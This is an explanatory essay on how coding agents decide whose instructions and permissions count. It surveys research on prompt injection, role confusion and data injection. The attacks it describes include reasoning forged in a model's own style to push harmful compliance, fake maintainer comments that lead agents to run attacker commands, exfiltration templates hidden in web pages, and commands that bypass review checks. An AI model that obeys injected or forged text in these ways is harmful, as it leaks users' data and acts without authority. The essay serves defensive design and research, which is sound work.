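The three indentation rules form one set, and the agent should follow the firm's rule. Nothing contradicts the request to repair the test or the line about deployment, so the agent should repair the test and deploy. The contributor's low rank doesn't matter, because nobody above him mentioned deployment.

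A ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but it does not establish whether a source should be giving that kind of instruction at all. The Model Spec handles this case better if the file arrives as tool output and nobody has delegated authority to it, because the agent then doesn't treat the deployment line as an instruction. The agent would also ignore the indentation rule, which the shop might want it to follow.

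The firm could add a rule at number 1 that forbids deployment without the release manager's approval. That rule would override the contributor's line unless the agent believed that the release manager had approved.

### How well models apply a ranking

Zhang and colleagues tested their scheme on 853 tasks. Half ask for a short Python program and attach 12 style instructions, such as rules on naming or quotation marks, with up to 12 privilege levels. The other half build on prompts from 46 real agents and use up to seven levels. The privilege numbers are random, and no instruction is disguised as an attack. To pass a task, a model must satisfy every winning instruction, and in the Python tasks its code must also pass unit tests.

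Under this all-or-nothing scoring, a model can score low even if it usually picks the right side of a conflict. The coding tasks average six winning style instructions. A model that followed each one 90% of the time, independently, would pass about $0.9^6$, or 53%, of these tasks before running any unit tests. The other half averages 12.8 instructions per task, and the same model would pass about 26%.

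The best of the thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. Human checks of the tasks and their grading suggest that at least 80% is attainable. To isolate the effect of conflict, Zhang and colleagues built three versions of the coding tasks with the same number of winning instructions. One had six levels and no conflicts, and the others had eight and twelve levels with increasing numbers of conflicts. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points from the easiest version to the hardest. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, which rose from 15.5% on the coding tasks with reasoning off to 60.9% at high effort.

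The format of the labels also affected results, although it shouldn't. When a larger number meant more privilege and the numbers no longer ran 1, 2, 3, GPT-5.4's score fell by 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 8.0. Shifting each number by up to three without changing the order reversed the result on 3.7% to 17.1% of tasks, depending on the model. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, but builders who rely on numbered tags should test the exact format their product uses.

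McCauley and colleagues, who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested fewer levels under more pressure. In some of their 2,323 conflict scenarios, a user's request conflicts with a system rule. In the others, a tool returns content that contains an unauthorised instruction. In the test most similar to a bad rule file, a simulated coding agent has to read a repository's README to do its task, and the README contains the instruction. They ran 32 model configurations five times each, along with 365 control scenarios without a conflict. The table compares some of their results with those of Zhang and colleagues, though the two teams may have run the same model with different settings.

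| Model | System over user | User over tool | Up to 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | not tested |
| Mean of 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% | not applicable |
| Controls without conflict, mean | 96.6% | 98.3% | not applicable |

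The controls show that the models could do the tasks, so most of the failures come from the conflict. Grok's results show that a model that obeys system rules may still follow instructions in text from tools. A model passes if it keeps to the higher-ranked requirement, so in some scenarios a refusal counts as a pass. However, the models fully or substantially completed the user's task in about 96% of a sample of 10,000 passes with injected tool content.

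On average, models resisted 94.0% of injected instructions to close other people's support tickets, but only 45.9% of those to answer in another language. Both kinds arrived through tool output and had the same rank, so the two rates should be close if models judged by source alone. Many models probably judge partly by how dangerous an instruction looks, and McCauley and colleagues acknowledge that providers' safety training may overlap with their tests. Claude Opus 4.6 is a clear exception, having passed in every category. The pattern is a problem for rule files because a harmful line in one can look routine, as "Deploy once the tests pass" would in many projects.

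The most detailed version of a system prompt warning about untrusted tool output raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same level and reached only 35.2%.

The README has no legitimate authority in any of these scenarios, so the correct response is always to ignore its instructions. An agent with a real rule file has to follow most of the lines and reject a few. A model could score 100% on these scenarios and still follow lines in a rule file that it should reject, or reject lines that it should follow.

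### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines the internals of models to find out why they can mistake text from a tool for a user's request. The software around a model encloses each message in special markers called role tags, which identify the message's role. An outsider who writes a web page cannot change the real tags, so if the model relied on them, it would treat the page's text as a tool result however it was phrased.

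In ordinary conversations, text in user tags reads like a request, and text in reasoning tags reads like someone thinking a problem through. A classifier trained on conversations could therefore appear to detect the tag when it had only learned the style. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 1,250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn, so that only the tag differed between versions.

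They then ran the passages through the model and recorded its hidden state $h_t$ at each token $t$ (a word or part of one), which is the list of numbers that represents the token at a given layer. A linear classifier, which they call a role probe, learned to predict the tag from $h_t$. Its estimate that a token belongs to the user is the token's "Userness":

$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

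The other roles have equivalent measures, including "CoTness" for the model's own reasoning, or chain of thought.

The main test used a short conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the reasoning passages averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's and assistant's text stayed at 5% or below. When Ye and colleagues removed all the tags, the reasoning passages still scored 83%, although the probe had learned only from tags. They then put the whole conversation in user tags, and the reasoning passages scored 85% CoTness and 2% Userness, which shows that style overrode the conflicting tags.

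The same thing happened in four open models with text from 200 real conversations. When Ye and colleagues moved users' messages into tool tags, as in a typical prompt injection, the text still scored 76% to 88% for the user role ("Userness") and never more than 20% for the tool role.

To test whether this affects behaviour, they had another model write fake reasoning in the target model's style and added it to harmful requests. Six OpenAI models, from gpt-oss-20b to GPT-5, had complied with at most 4% of the requests in baseline tests. With the forged reasoning, the rate ranged from 17% to over 80%. Removing the style from the forgeries while keeping the argument cut the average rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones, which suggests the models adopted the conclusion without examining the argument.

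The probe's reading also predicted which attempts would succeed. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 attempts with styled and restyled forgeries by CoTness. Attempts succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. To test agents, they wrote 212 templates around the same command to send out a private file, hid these in web pages, and sampled 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the highest. Since the command was always the same, its content cannot explain the difference. Templates that simply declared the text to be the user's made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness.

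The probes need access to a model's internals, so Ye and colleagues could test GPT-5 only through its outputs. They used the probes on only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear probe also detects only one kind of pattern, so it could miss the tag if a model records it in another form. Userness predicted attack success, which is good evidence that the pattern matters, but 30% of the attempts in the highest Userness group still failed, so something else was stopping them. Ye and colleagues believe that current models mostly recognise attacks they have seen in training. That would also fit the gap between closing tickets and changing languages.

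If the account is right, the model may give the rules in a file as much weight as a user's instructions, even inside a tool tag, because rules are commands addressed to the agent and so read like a user's messages. This is useful when the file is trustworthy, but it also means that labeling a stranger's file "untrusted" may do less than the builder expects. Training the model to discount commands in files would also lead it to ignore rules that the shop wants followed.

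Ye and colleagues found that text registers less strongly as system text the later it appears in the input, and that inserting system tags further along had no effect. A harness that adds the firm's policy late in a long session therefore can't rely on the system tag to make the model treat it as system text.

### When the forged item is the source itself

An attacker doesn't have to give an agent any instruction if he can forge the data it uses to decide whom to believe. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe a developer who asks an agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. The tool that fetches the discussion returns each comment with its author's name and role. The attacker posts a comment that imitates this format, so it appears to contain a second comment from a maintainer.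 Ordinary software would read the text as one comment, but the model reads it as two and runs the attacker's command as the fix the user asked for.

Choi and colleagues divide the agent's data into a trusted part $D_T$, such as author names that the service supplies, and an untrusted part $D_U$, such as the text of comments. The attacker can add material $D_A$ only to $D_U$. With $I$ for the legitimate instructions and $\Vert$ for "with this added", ordinary instruction injection makes the model act as if the material were an instruction:

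$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

Data injection makes it act as if the material were trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

A defence that separates instructions from data blocks the first result but not the second, where the forged material is still treated as data.

The attack worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. By default, all three ask the user before running a shell command, but they displayed reasoning that repeated the false attribution, so a user would probably have approved the command. In a variant, the description of a proposed code change imitated the record of a completed check, and the agents merged the change without reading the real code. All three companies acknowledged the reports.

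Classic injection attacks on databases have to match the punctuation the database software expects. Language models process punctuation less strictly, so a rough imitation can work. When Choi and colleagues tested six models on data in JSON, a common format for tool results, between 31.3% and 43.3% of the forgeries succeeded, even though the software had marked the attacker's quotation marks as plain text. Forgeries with dollar signs in place of the quotation marks still succeeded 38.8% of the time on GPT-5.2.

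They also compared the two kinds of attack on an agent that ran GPT-5.2 with no added defence. It followed 0.2% of 935 injected instructions, but 49.1% of 108 data forgeries succeeded. The comparison is not quite even, because the injected instructions came from an existing public benchmark and OpenAI may have trained against similar attacks, while the forgeries were new. Still, a builder who tested only injected instructions would have concluded that this agent was almost immune to attack.

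A label is useful only if an attacker can't forge it. Adding an unpredictable suffix to each field name reduced attack success on JSON data to at most 3.0% when the attacker didn't know the suffix. In the agent test, the same measure only reduced attack success from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the remaining successful attacks involved whole lists. For example, an agent that was adding up transactions included the fake one although its label was wrong. The label helps only if the model checks it, and nothing forces the model to do so. Zhang and colleagues propose privilege numbers, which an attacker could also forge by tagging his own text with a high rank. They acknowledge this risk and assume that a trusted party assigns the tags.

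### Can training settle who has authority?

Some of these results support the view that models can learn to recognise sources reliably. In the same tool scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored every unauthorised instruction and Qwen 3 235B ignored about one in twenty, so the difference lies in the models. Even Ye and colleagues leave open the possibility that training could work. They want models whose internal states keep roles apart, and suggest using probes to check whether a new training method achieves that or only teaches the model to recognise more attack patterns. Choi and colleagues also suggest extending training to teach models to separate trusted from untrusted data.

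The opposing view is that a model's judgement about who has authority should never determine what an agent is permitted to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points deployers to deterministic controls such as closed environments and least privilege. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises having application code check every tool call against what the authenticated user is authorised to do.

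This view applies even if models are good at deciding which text counts as an instruction. A low failure rate is an average over the attacks in one test, and a real attacker can keep changing the text until an attack works. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which people and adaptive programs succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which relies on persuasion and pretext.

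Better training also cannot supply facts missing from the text. A model with perfect role perception would correctly identify the contributor's file as the source of a claim about the release manager's approval, but it could not determine whether the approval exists.

However, software can't make the whole decision. Someone still has to work out which indentation rule applies, or whether "finish the release" was meant to include going live, and no permission table contains the answer. Strict controls can also make an agent much less useful. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the only defence that stopped every forgery was a strict form of tracking where each piece of data came from. It reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

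The case against letting the model decide permission is convincing for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as deploying, sending mail and using keys. Within the limits that software sets, the model's judgement about sources still determines most of what the agent does, so it is worth choosing a model that ranks sources well. The shop can add a column to its inventory for what each source may decide. AGENTS.md may set code style and which tests to run. The marketplace skill may set the layout of release notes, and the supplier's tool descriptions may explain how to call its tools. None of the three may authorise a deployment, regardless of any approval written in it or which message the harness puts it in.

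## Working out what the agent may do when rules disagree

The shop now has a list of what each source may decide, but the harness still has to produce a single decision for each tool call. Two sources may disagree about an action, or one may not mention it. The builder therefore needs a fixed rule for combining grants, which allow an action, with refusals, which forbid it. Without one, the result depends on the order in which the code happens to read the settings.

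### Five ways to combine grants and refusals

Let $G_i$ be the actions that source $i$ grants and $D_i$ those it refuses. A union permits an action if any source grants it, so the result is as loose as the loosest source. An intersection permits an action only if every source grants it:

$$G_1 \cap G_2 \cap \dots \cap G_n$$

"Refusal first" collects all the grants and then removes everything that any source refuses:

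$$(G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_n) \setminus (D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_n)$$

Intersection and refusal first both block an action if any source refuses it, but they differ when a source doesn't mention the action. If the firm's policy doesn't mention mail, intersection blocks mail, whereas refusal first allows it as long as some other source grants it.

A harness can also follow one rule and ignore the other. It can follow the more specific rule, so "mail the test log to the supplier" overrides "send no mail" because it covers fewer cases. Or it can follow whichever rule it loaded last. Both methods make it easy to add exceptions, but an outsider can override a rule by writing a narrower one or getting one loaded later.

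*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) compares how policy engines, the programs that evaluate access rules, resolve conflicts between rules. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission. OPA relies on the order in which it loads bundles of rules, and the older XACML standard lets policy writers choose a method for each set of policies. Joshi and colleagues prefer named priorities, which are separate statements that one particular rule outranks another. In their example, an organisation forbids agents to export regulated data but permits it for an agent with a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy. A stated priority means the permission overrides the prohibition, and a credential from any other issuer has no effect.

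They argue that engines with flat rule lists can't express this policy. That seems too strong as far as the verdict goes, since the organisation could write the exception into the prohibition, forbidding export unless the agent holds the credential. Stating the priority separately does let a higher authority own it and an auditor see which rule took precedence.

### The shop's agent in sets

The developer now asks for a smaller job, correcting the wording of an error message. The shop runs its tests on a separate server, so the agent needs only to read and write files. AGENTS.md, however, contains a line that asks the agent to read the change log and mail it to an outside address after every change. Counting reading and writing separately, there are five possible actions and four sources:

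| Source | Set |
|---|---|
| Credential, $K$ | read, write, run, send, deploy |
| User, $U$ | read, write, run, send |
| Task, $T$ | read, write |
| Outside rule, $R$ | read, send |

If the harness checks only the credential, it finds that $send \in K$ and the mail goes out. If it takes the intersection of the first three sources, it gets

$$K \cap U \cap T = \{read,\ write\}$$

and refuses to send. The user's limit would not have been enough, because the developer lets the agent send mail in general and $K \cap U$ still contains $send$. Only the task excludes it.

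The outside rule does not belong in this intersection. Including it would leave only $read$, and the agent could no longer correct the message. $R$ is a list of things that someone wants done, and the contributor has no standing to set the limits of the developer's task. The harness should work out the permitted set without him and then see how much of his request falls inside it:

$$R \cap (K \cap U \cap T) = \{read\}$$

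The agent may read the change log as the line asks, but not mail it.

The next table applies each method to the same sources. It treats anything not on the task's list as refused. In the last two rows, the credential sets the outer limit, and the method resolves conflicts among the other three sources within that limit.

| Method | Permitted actions | Mail goes out? |
|---|---|---|
| Credential alone | All five | Yes |
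| Union | All five | Yes |
| Intersection of $K$, $U$ and $T$ | read, write | No |
| Refusal first | read, write | No |
| Most specific rule, with ties refused | read, write, send | Yes |
| Latest rule, with AGENTS.md loaded last | read, write, send | Yes |

The refusal-first rule gives the safe answer here only because the table counts some actions as refused under the task's list, $T$. If the harness reads $T$ only as a list of what the task needs, the only refusal left is the user's refusal of deployment, so the agent may run commands and send mail.

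The intersection also depends on who writes $T$. If the model works out what the task needs after reading AGENTS.md, the contributor's line can lead it to include sending in $T$, and the harness will then permit the mail. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* calls such a design circular and requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even output produced in advance. The shop could meet this requirement by having the developer pick from a few prepared profiles, such as "text correction" with only $read$ and $write$. Someone then has to maintain the profiles, and a badly designed one will block legitimate work.

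### Whose agreement counts

How strict an intersection is depends on whose permissions it includes. The developer's agreement is enough for the error message, but the firm also requires the release manager's approval for a deployment. *SARC* has the architect declare whether its all-of or any-of rule applies to each class of action. The all-of rule covers a purchase that needs approval from the requester, a manager and the finance department, while the any-of rule covers an emergency exception that any senior clinician may authorise. All-of is the default, and an architect who chooses any-of must also specify which principals qualify.

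The two rules can be nested. If the release manager has a deputy, a deployment at the shop needs

$$A_{developer} \cap (A_{manager} \cup A_{deputy})$$

where each $A$ is the set of actions that person has authorised. Without the brackets, a careless programmer could produce a check that the deputy alone can satisfy.

*SARC* then intersects the result with the authority of each agent along the way, so authority can shrink but never grow as work passes between agents. If nothing is left, the workflow stops. This check misses cases where an agent keeps some permissions but not enough for its task. For example, an agent left with $\{read\}$ passes the check but can't correct an error message, because that requires write permission. To catch the problem before work starts, a builder should test whether the permitted set includes everything the task needs.

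*SARC* also labels each constraint with the principals whose authority must be present for it to apply, because a contract between two parties can't govern an action that only one of them has authorised. This is a second reason to avoid a careless any-of rule, since an action that goes ahead without one party's authority may also not be subject to the constraints that depend on that party.

The evidence for the architecture comes from a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. The system took no action that violated its hard limits, but the simulation assumed that the checks represented those limits exactly. The simulation compared *SARC* with other kinds of control, such as filtering outputs and auditing afterwards, but did not compare all-of with any-of.

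### Combining three verdicts

A set of permitted actions can only allow or forbid an action, but a firm often wants a person to review the action first. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* addresses this with AgentBound, a framework that combines the judgements of three authorities: the agent's credential, the owner's signed rules (which the paper calls a constitution) and the target site's description of the action. That description includes how visible the action is and whether anyone can reverse it.

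Each authority returns permit, review or deny, along with any constraints and obligations. AgentBound takes the strictest verdict:

$$v = \max(v_{credential},\ v_{owner},\ v_{site}), \quad permit < review < deny$$

Constraints from all sources apply together, so if one source caps a payment at $500 and another at $200, the cap is $200. Obligations from all sources apply too. In the paper's example, an agent wants to launch an advertising campaign. Its credential permits the launch, but the owner's constitution requires review, so the verdict is review and a person must approve. That approval satisfies only the owner's requirement, so it could not have allowed the launch if the credential had denied it.

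If the shop's agent lacked access, the developer's yes to a pop-up question would not grant it. The owner's requirement for review would also still apply even if a site described the action as harmless.

Taking the strictest verdict blocks more legitimate actions as the number of authorities grows. If three checks each wrongly stop one legitimate action in twenty, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%, of legitimate actions. The paper proposes a benchmark that would compare the credential alone with two and then three authorities, but it reports no results. It also places prompt injection outside its scope. The check on a deployment applies regardless of why the model requested it, but the verdict depends on a description of the action that includes its risk category and context. If the model supplies those details, injected text can influence the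 verdict through them.

### Should outside rules only be able to narrow?

Intersection and the strictest verdict suggest a simple principle for a stranger's rules, which is that they may only narrow what the agent can do. A marketplace skill could put a folder off limits but could not open one. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, a description of a harness for local agents, list the opposite as a threat: a plugin, skill, server or sub-agent that expands the agent's actions beyond what the user expected. If $P$ is the permitted set without the outside rule and $P'$ the set with it, the principle requires

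$$P' \subseteq P$$

Checking whether an outside rule only narrows an agent's permission is hard because a permission has several dimensions, such as the recipient, the amount, the time and whether a person must approve. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, calls one state of authority no more permissive than another only if that holds in every governed dimension. The wider state then allows every request that the narrower one allows, but some pairs of states can't be ranked. For example, a rule that limits deployments to the night but drops the release manager's approval narrows the permission in one dimension and widens it in another. A harness that lets outside rules only narrow permissions should reject the whole rule.

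The harness should also recalculate $P'$ from scratch whenever the rules change. If it subtracts from the last result instead, a restriction will remain after the rule that imposed it is gone. Shajari's design lets authority shrink and recover, up to a limit the principal has declared. In one example, a trading agent loses its right to trade unsupervised when the market is disrupted, and new evidence can later restore that right. The tests cover only one simulated trading setting, so they don't show how well anyone can define the dimensions for other work.

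### Duties are not permissions

A rule to skip the security scan before each release satisfies $P' \subseteq P$ because the agent only does less than before, but the shop loses a protection. The scan is something the agent must do, and a set of permitted actions can't represent that requirement.

Deontic logic, the logic of permission and obligation, distinguishes between the two. The policy language that Joshi and colleagues use has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release the agent from obligations. In his line about the scan, the contributor tries to grant a dispensation, which he has no authority to do.

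The principle can be repaired by tracking duties separately. With $O$ for the duties in force without the outside rule and $O'$ for those in force with it, an outside rule is acceptable only if

$$P' \subseteq P \quad \text{and} \quad O \subseteq O'$$

An outsider may then remove permissions and add duties, but may not add permissions or remove duties. Removing a permission can still make an existing duty impossible. A rule against running any commands, for example, prevents the scan without mentioning it, because the agent has to run a command to carry out the scan. Adding a duty can also require a new action. "Mail the change log after every change" requires the agent to send mail. The harness therefore has to check that the agent can still perform its existing duties within $P'$, and that any added duty needs only actions already in $P'$.

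Joshi and colleagues attach duties to permissions. In one of their examples, an agent may install software on a managed machine but must then notify the head of information security. When the agent installs something, the system records the duty before returning the result, tells the agent about the duty, and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. The system guarantees that the duty exists but only monitors whether the agent performs it.

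That works for a notice or a report, but not for a security scan, because the new version would be live before anyone noticed that the scan was missing. The shop should instead make the scan a condition of deployment. If the deployment service accepts only versions with a passing result from the scanner, it will refuse the deployment when a rule leads the agent to skip the scan.

Some dispensations are legitimate. In a longer example, Joshi and colleagues forbid a payments agent to make high-value payments unless the treasury approves, and require that these payments be reported to the US authorities within 15 days. The law exempts certain counterparties from this reporting, so the policy includes a dispensation that waives the duty for them. The exemption depends on how the policy itself classifies the counterparty, so claiming an exemption in a message would not change it.

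The example also shows how easily such policies go wrong. As printed, it has no rule permitting ordinary small payments, so the default refusal would block them all unless the treasury approved. It also applies the reporting duty to every approved payment, regardless of size. The code is only an illustration. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that writing such policies takes expertise in both governance and logic, and that their language lacks a tool for finding conflicts in advance. Their prototype returns decisions in under 10 milliseconds, but it checks credentials by matching the issuer's name and does not yet verify signatures. They also say there is still no formal way to let a lower authority extend a higher one's rules without overriding them, which is close to what the shop wants from a skill or a rule file.

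### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that already contains the loop between model and tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examined the public code of three frameworks, each at a fixed version: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. It looked at whether anything checks the actual values in the model's tool request before the tool runs.

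By default, none of the three did. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes on the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit restricts which kinds of action the agent may take and relies on a key with limited scope, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and other details the model supplied. A builder can add human approval to LangChain, and the author of a LlamaIndex tool can write it into the tool.

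These frameworks therefore check whether $send$ is in the set, but not who will receive the mail. An intersection of sets of tool names has the same weakness, however carefully the builder chooses its sources. If a task requires mailing one supplier, $send$ has to be in $T$, and the agent can then mail anyone. The sets need to contain more specific permissions, such as "send to this address".

To demonstrate the gap, the paper used a fixed tool request, in place of a manipulated model's output, to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal code carried out the request against a mock payment system, and a companion test with LlamaIndex showed the same gap. The paper then put its own control, ScopeGate, between the model and the tool. ScopeGate refuses any tool the operator's policy doesn't cover, any restricted value that isn't on an approved list, and any amount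 outside a set range. It also requires a key that prevents the same payment from running twice, and refuses the request if any part of the check fails. ScopeGate blocked the redirected payout because the attacker's account was not on the approved list.

ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, though the same tests had exposed a fault in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as a valid amount. In another run, a different model received the reason for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorised requests, and ScopeGate refused all of them. ScopeGate made no wrong refusals in tests of honest use, but there were only ten trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

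One researcher designed both the control and most of the attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how the control would perform against a determined attacker. The finding about default behaviour is stronger, since anyone can check it in the published code. Products built on these frameworks may not be vulnerable, because their builders may have added checks, and Stripe may run others on its own servers. The paper reports no specific vulnerability and treats closing the gap as work left to the frameworks' users.

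### Several routes to the same result

Checking each call is not enough if the agent can reach the same result another way. *AuthorityLens* therefore measures results instead of settings. Its 599 outcomes include deleting a file outside the project and reading a file of credentials. The participants that might cause them include the user, the agent and any model that reviews the agent's requests.

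The basic unit is the minimal sufficient coalition, a group that can produce the outcome and would no longer be able to if any member left. If $N_r$ is the set of participants that route $r$ requires, a group $S$ can produce the outcome when

$$N_r \subseteq S \quad \text{for at least one route } r$$

Everyone a route requires must take part, as under *SARC*'s all-of rule, but any one route is enough to reach the outcome. Adding an approval step to one route therefore gives no protection if another route leads to the same outcome without that step.

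The researchers applied this to 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. The table gives results for the configurations without Gemini's optional model reviewer, and some counts were obtained by subtraction. The last column gives the smallest number of participants needed for each reachable outcome, averaged over those outcomes.

| Configuration | Outcomes reachable, of 599 | Reachable by the agent alone | Average participants needed |
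|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: Ask, Auto | 597 | 318 | 1.47 |
| Codex: Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode: Build, Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI: Default | 552 | 79 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI: Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 1.69 |
| Gemini CLI: Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI: Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.09 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes. It mainly lets the agent reach 279 outcomes alone that otherwise require another participant, which raises the share it can reach alone from 53% to 100%. The other participant is the user in Ask mode and a reviewing model in Auto mode. The reviewing model can also bring about 134 outcomes by itself.

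The two Plan modes show that a setting's name is poor evidence of what the agent can do. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the built-in editing tool but leaves the command line available, so the agent can reach the same outcomes as in Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Turning on Gemini's model reviewer in Default mode raises the average number of participants from 1.86 to 2.84, but every outcome stays reachable.

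In Codex and OpenCode, the researchers also found that some commands could bypass the check that should have sent them for review. Codex's sandbox still prevented the agent from deleting files outside the project without approval, but OpenCode had no sandbox, so its agent could delete them without asking. The researchers reported these findings privately to both developers in September 2026 and had not received confirmation at the time of writing.

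*AuthorityLens* records which outcomes are possible, but not how often they happen or how much harm they would do, and it gives all 599 equal weight. If the researchers missed a route, the agent could reach more outcomes, or need fewer participants, than the table shows. The participant count may also overstate the protection because it counts each reviewer as independent and attentive, even though people accept most permission prompts.

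### One builder's order of precedence

Most harnesses combine sets of permissions with other controls, which may include lists of forbidden actions, protected folders, modes that set how often the harness asks for approval, and hooks, which are programs that run at fixed points and can allow or block a call. Resham Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes how these layers should interact, based on building a private desktop harness called Crewroom and trying out ten others by hand. The paper presents 30 design decisions, each on a "card" that gives the options and their drawbacks, a condition that should always hold, the cases likely to break it, and a test.

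An agent's rules can come from the user, the project, the organisation and other tools. Merging them all is simplest, but it lets a repository's files widen the agent's permissions. Accepting wider permissions only from the user's own files is safer but less convenient. A middle option is to accept them from a project once the user has said that its folder can be trusted.

Whichever option the builder chooses, the card sets three conditions. The harness must decide whether to refuse an action before it considers the mode, any hook, an automatic checker or a request for approval. No later layer may turn a refusal, or a rule that requires asking, into permission. A project file may widen permissions only after the user trusts the folder.

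The card's list of cases that break the conditions is useful for reviewing other harnesses. A hook's "allow" may override a refusal, or an old standing approval may override a newer prohibition. A project file may leave the list of allowed commands untouched but add directories, change the default mode or loosen the sandbox. The model may write "already approved" in its description of a command. Two other cards cover extensions that grant themselves rights and where the harness stores standing approvals.

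To test P1, a builder runs every combination of rule type, mode, hook answer and danger warning, and confirms that the strongest refusal always takes effect. The builder then gives every setting a more permissive value in each file the harness reads, and checks that nothing changes before the user trusts the folder. Following the card makes more work for users who relied on a repository's shared list of allowed commands, because they must approve each command until they trust the folder or write their own rules.

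Crewroom does not meet P1. Joshi's tests support the conditions on later layers and project files, but Crewroom failed the condition that refusals come first. Joshi applied a 30-item checklist, one item per card, to the harness: 11 items held, 14 failed and 5 were untested. An item counted as failed if any tested part of it failed. This is one builder's self-assessment, with no second rater, and most of the scenarios ran only once. Joshi reports only the verdict for P1 and withholds the details, so an outsider can't tell how serious the fault is. The result doesn't show how common such faults are, but it does show that a builder can write down the right order of precedence and still ship code that doesn't follow it.

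## Checking parts that are safe alone and harmful together

Even with the right order of precedence, a harness decides on each call separately, and people usually approve skills and rules one at a time. Neither process catches the shop's logging problem, because the rules on full logging and on mailing the test log are each acceptable alone but together leak the password.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, describe what separate reviews leave out. They treat a skill $s$ as a set of capabilities and write $G(s)$ for every sequence in which an agent could use some or all of them, each at most once. Two skills together allow all the sequences of each, plus those that mix the two:

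$$E_{ij} = G(s_i \oplus s_j) \setminus (G(s_i) \cup G(s_j))$$

If one skill only reads files and another only sends messages, each allows one sequence of actions. Together they allow four sequences without repeated actions, including "read, then send". Two skills with two different capabilities each allow 4 such sequences separately but 64 together, so someone who studies the skills separately never considers 56 of the 64. Most of those 56 are harmless or pointless, and the count doesn't show which ones matter. It does show that two safe skills may form an unsafe combination, even though each skill in a safe combination must be safe.

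### Three ways for harm to pass between skills

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built a set of tests called SCR-Bench around three mechanisms.

In capability flow, one skill finds something and another acts on it. At the shop, one skill might list the files that contain customer addresses, and another might create a public link for any file it receives. Neither exposes the addresses alone, because the first can't publish files and the second can't find the addresses. But if the developer asks for a shareable report on data storage, the agent may pass the listed files to the second skill and publish the addresses.

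In trust transfer, one skill's favorable assessment makes a later action look legitimate. Suppose the shop has a skill that reviews other skills, and it reports that a new one from the marketplace looks safe. The reviewing skill installs nothing itself, but its report leads the agent to install a harmful skill that it would otherwise have declined.

In authorisation confusion, the agent mistakes advice for approval. A compliance skill might rate the risk of a proposed deployment as acceptable under the firm's policy. The agent reads this as the release manager's approval and deploys.

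### Path risk

Xie and colleagues call a series of linked skills a path, written $\pi$, and make its risk depend on the context $h$, meaning the task and the state of the session:

$$r_\pi(h) = a_\pi(h)\, q_\pi(h)$$

Here $a$ is the probability that the agent takes the path, and $q$ is the probability of harm if it does. Suppose the shop's agent passes the file list to the link-making skill in 10% of the sessions where it prepares a storage report, and 30% of those lists include real customer addresses. The path risk is $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$, or 3% of storage-report sessions.

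The two factors need different fixes. An instruction not to combine the skills can lower $a$, and if the agent then combines them half as often, the risk falls to 1.5%. If the link-making skill can only open files in a public folder, $q$ falls almost to zero, however often the agent takes the path. A favourable review can raise both factors, because it makes the agent more likely to continue and less likely to examine its next step.

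An agent usually has many possible paths. If $N$ paths have an average risk of $\bar r$, Xie and colleagues approximate the chance that at least one causes harm as

$$R = 1 - (1 - \bar r)^N$$

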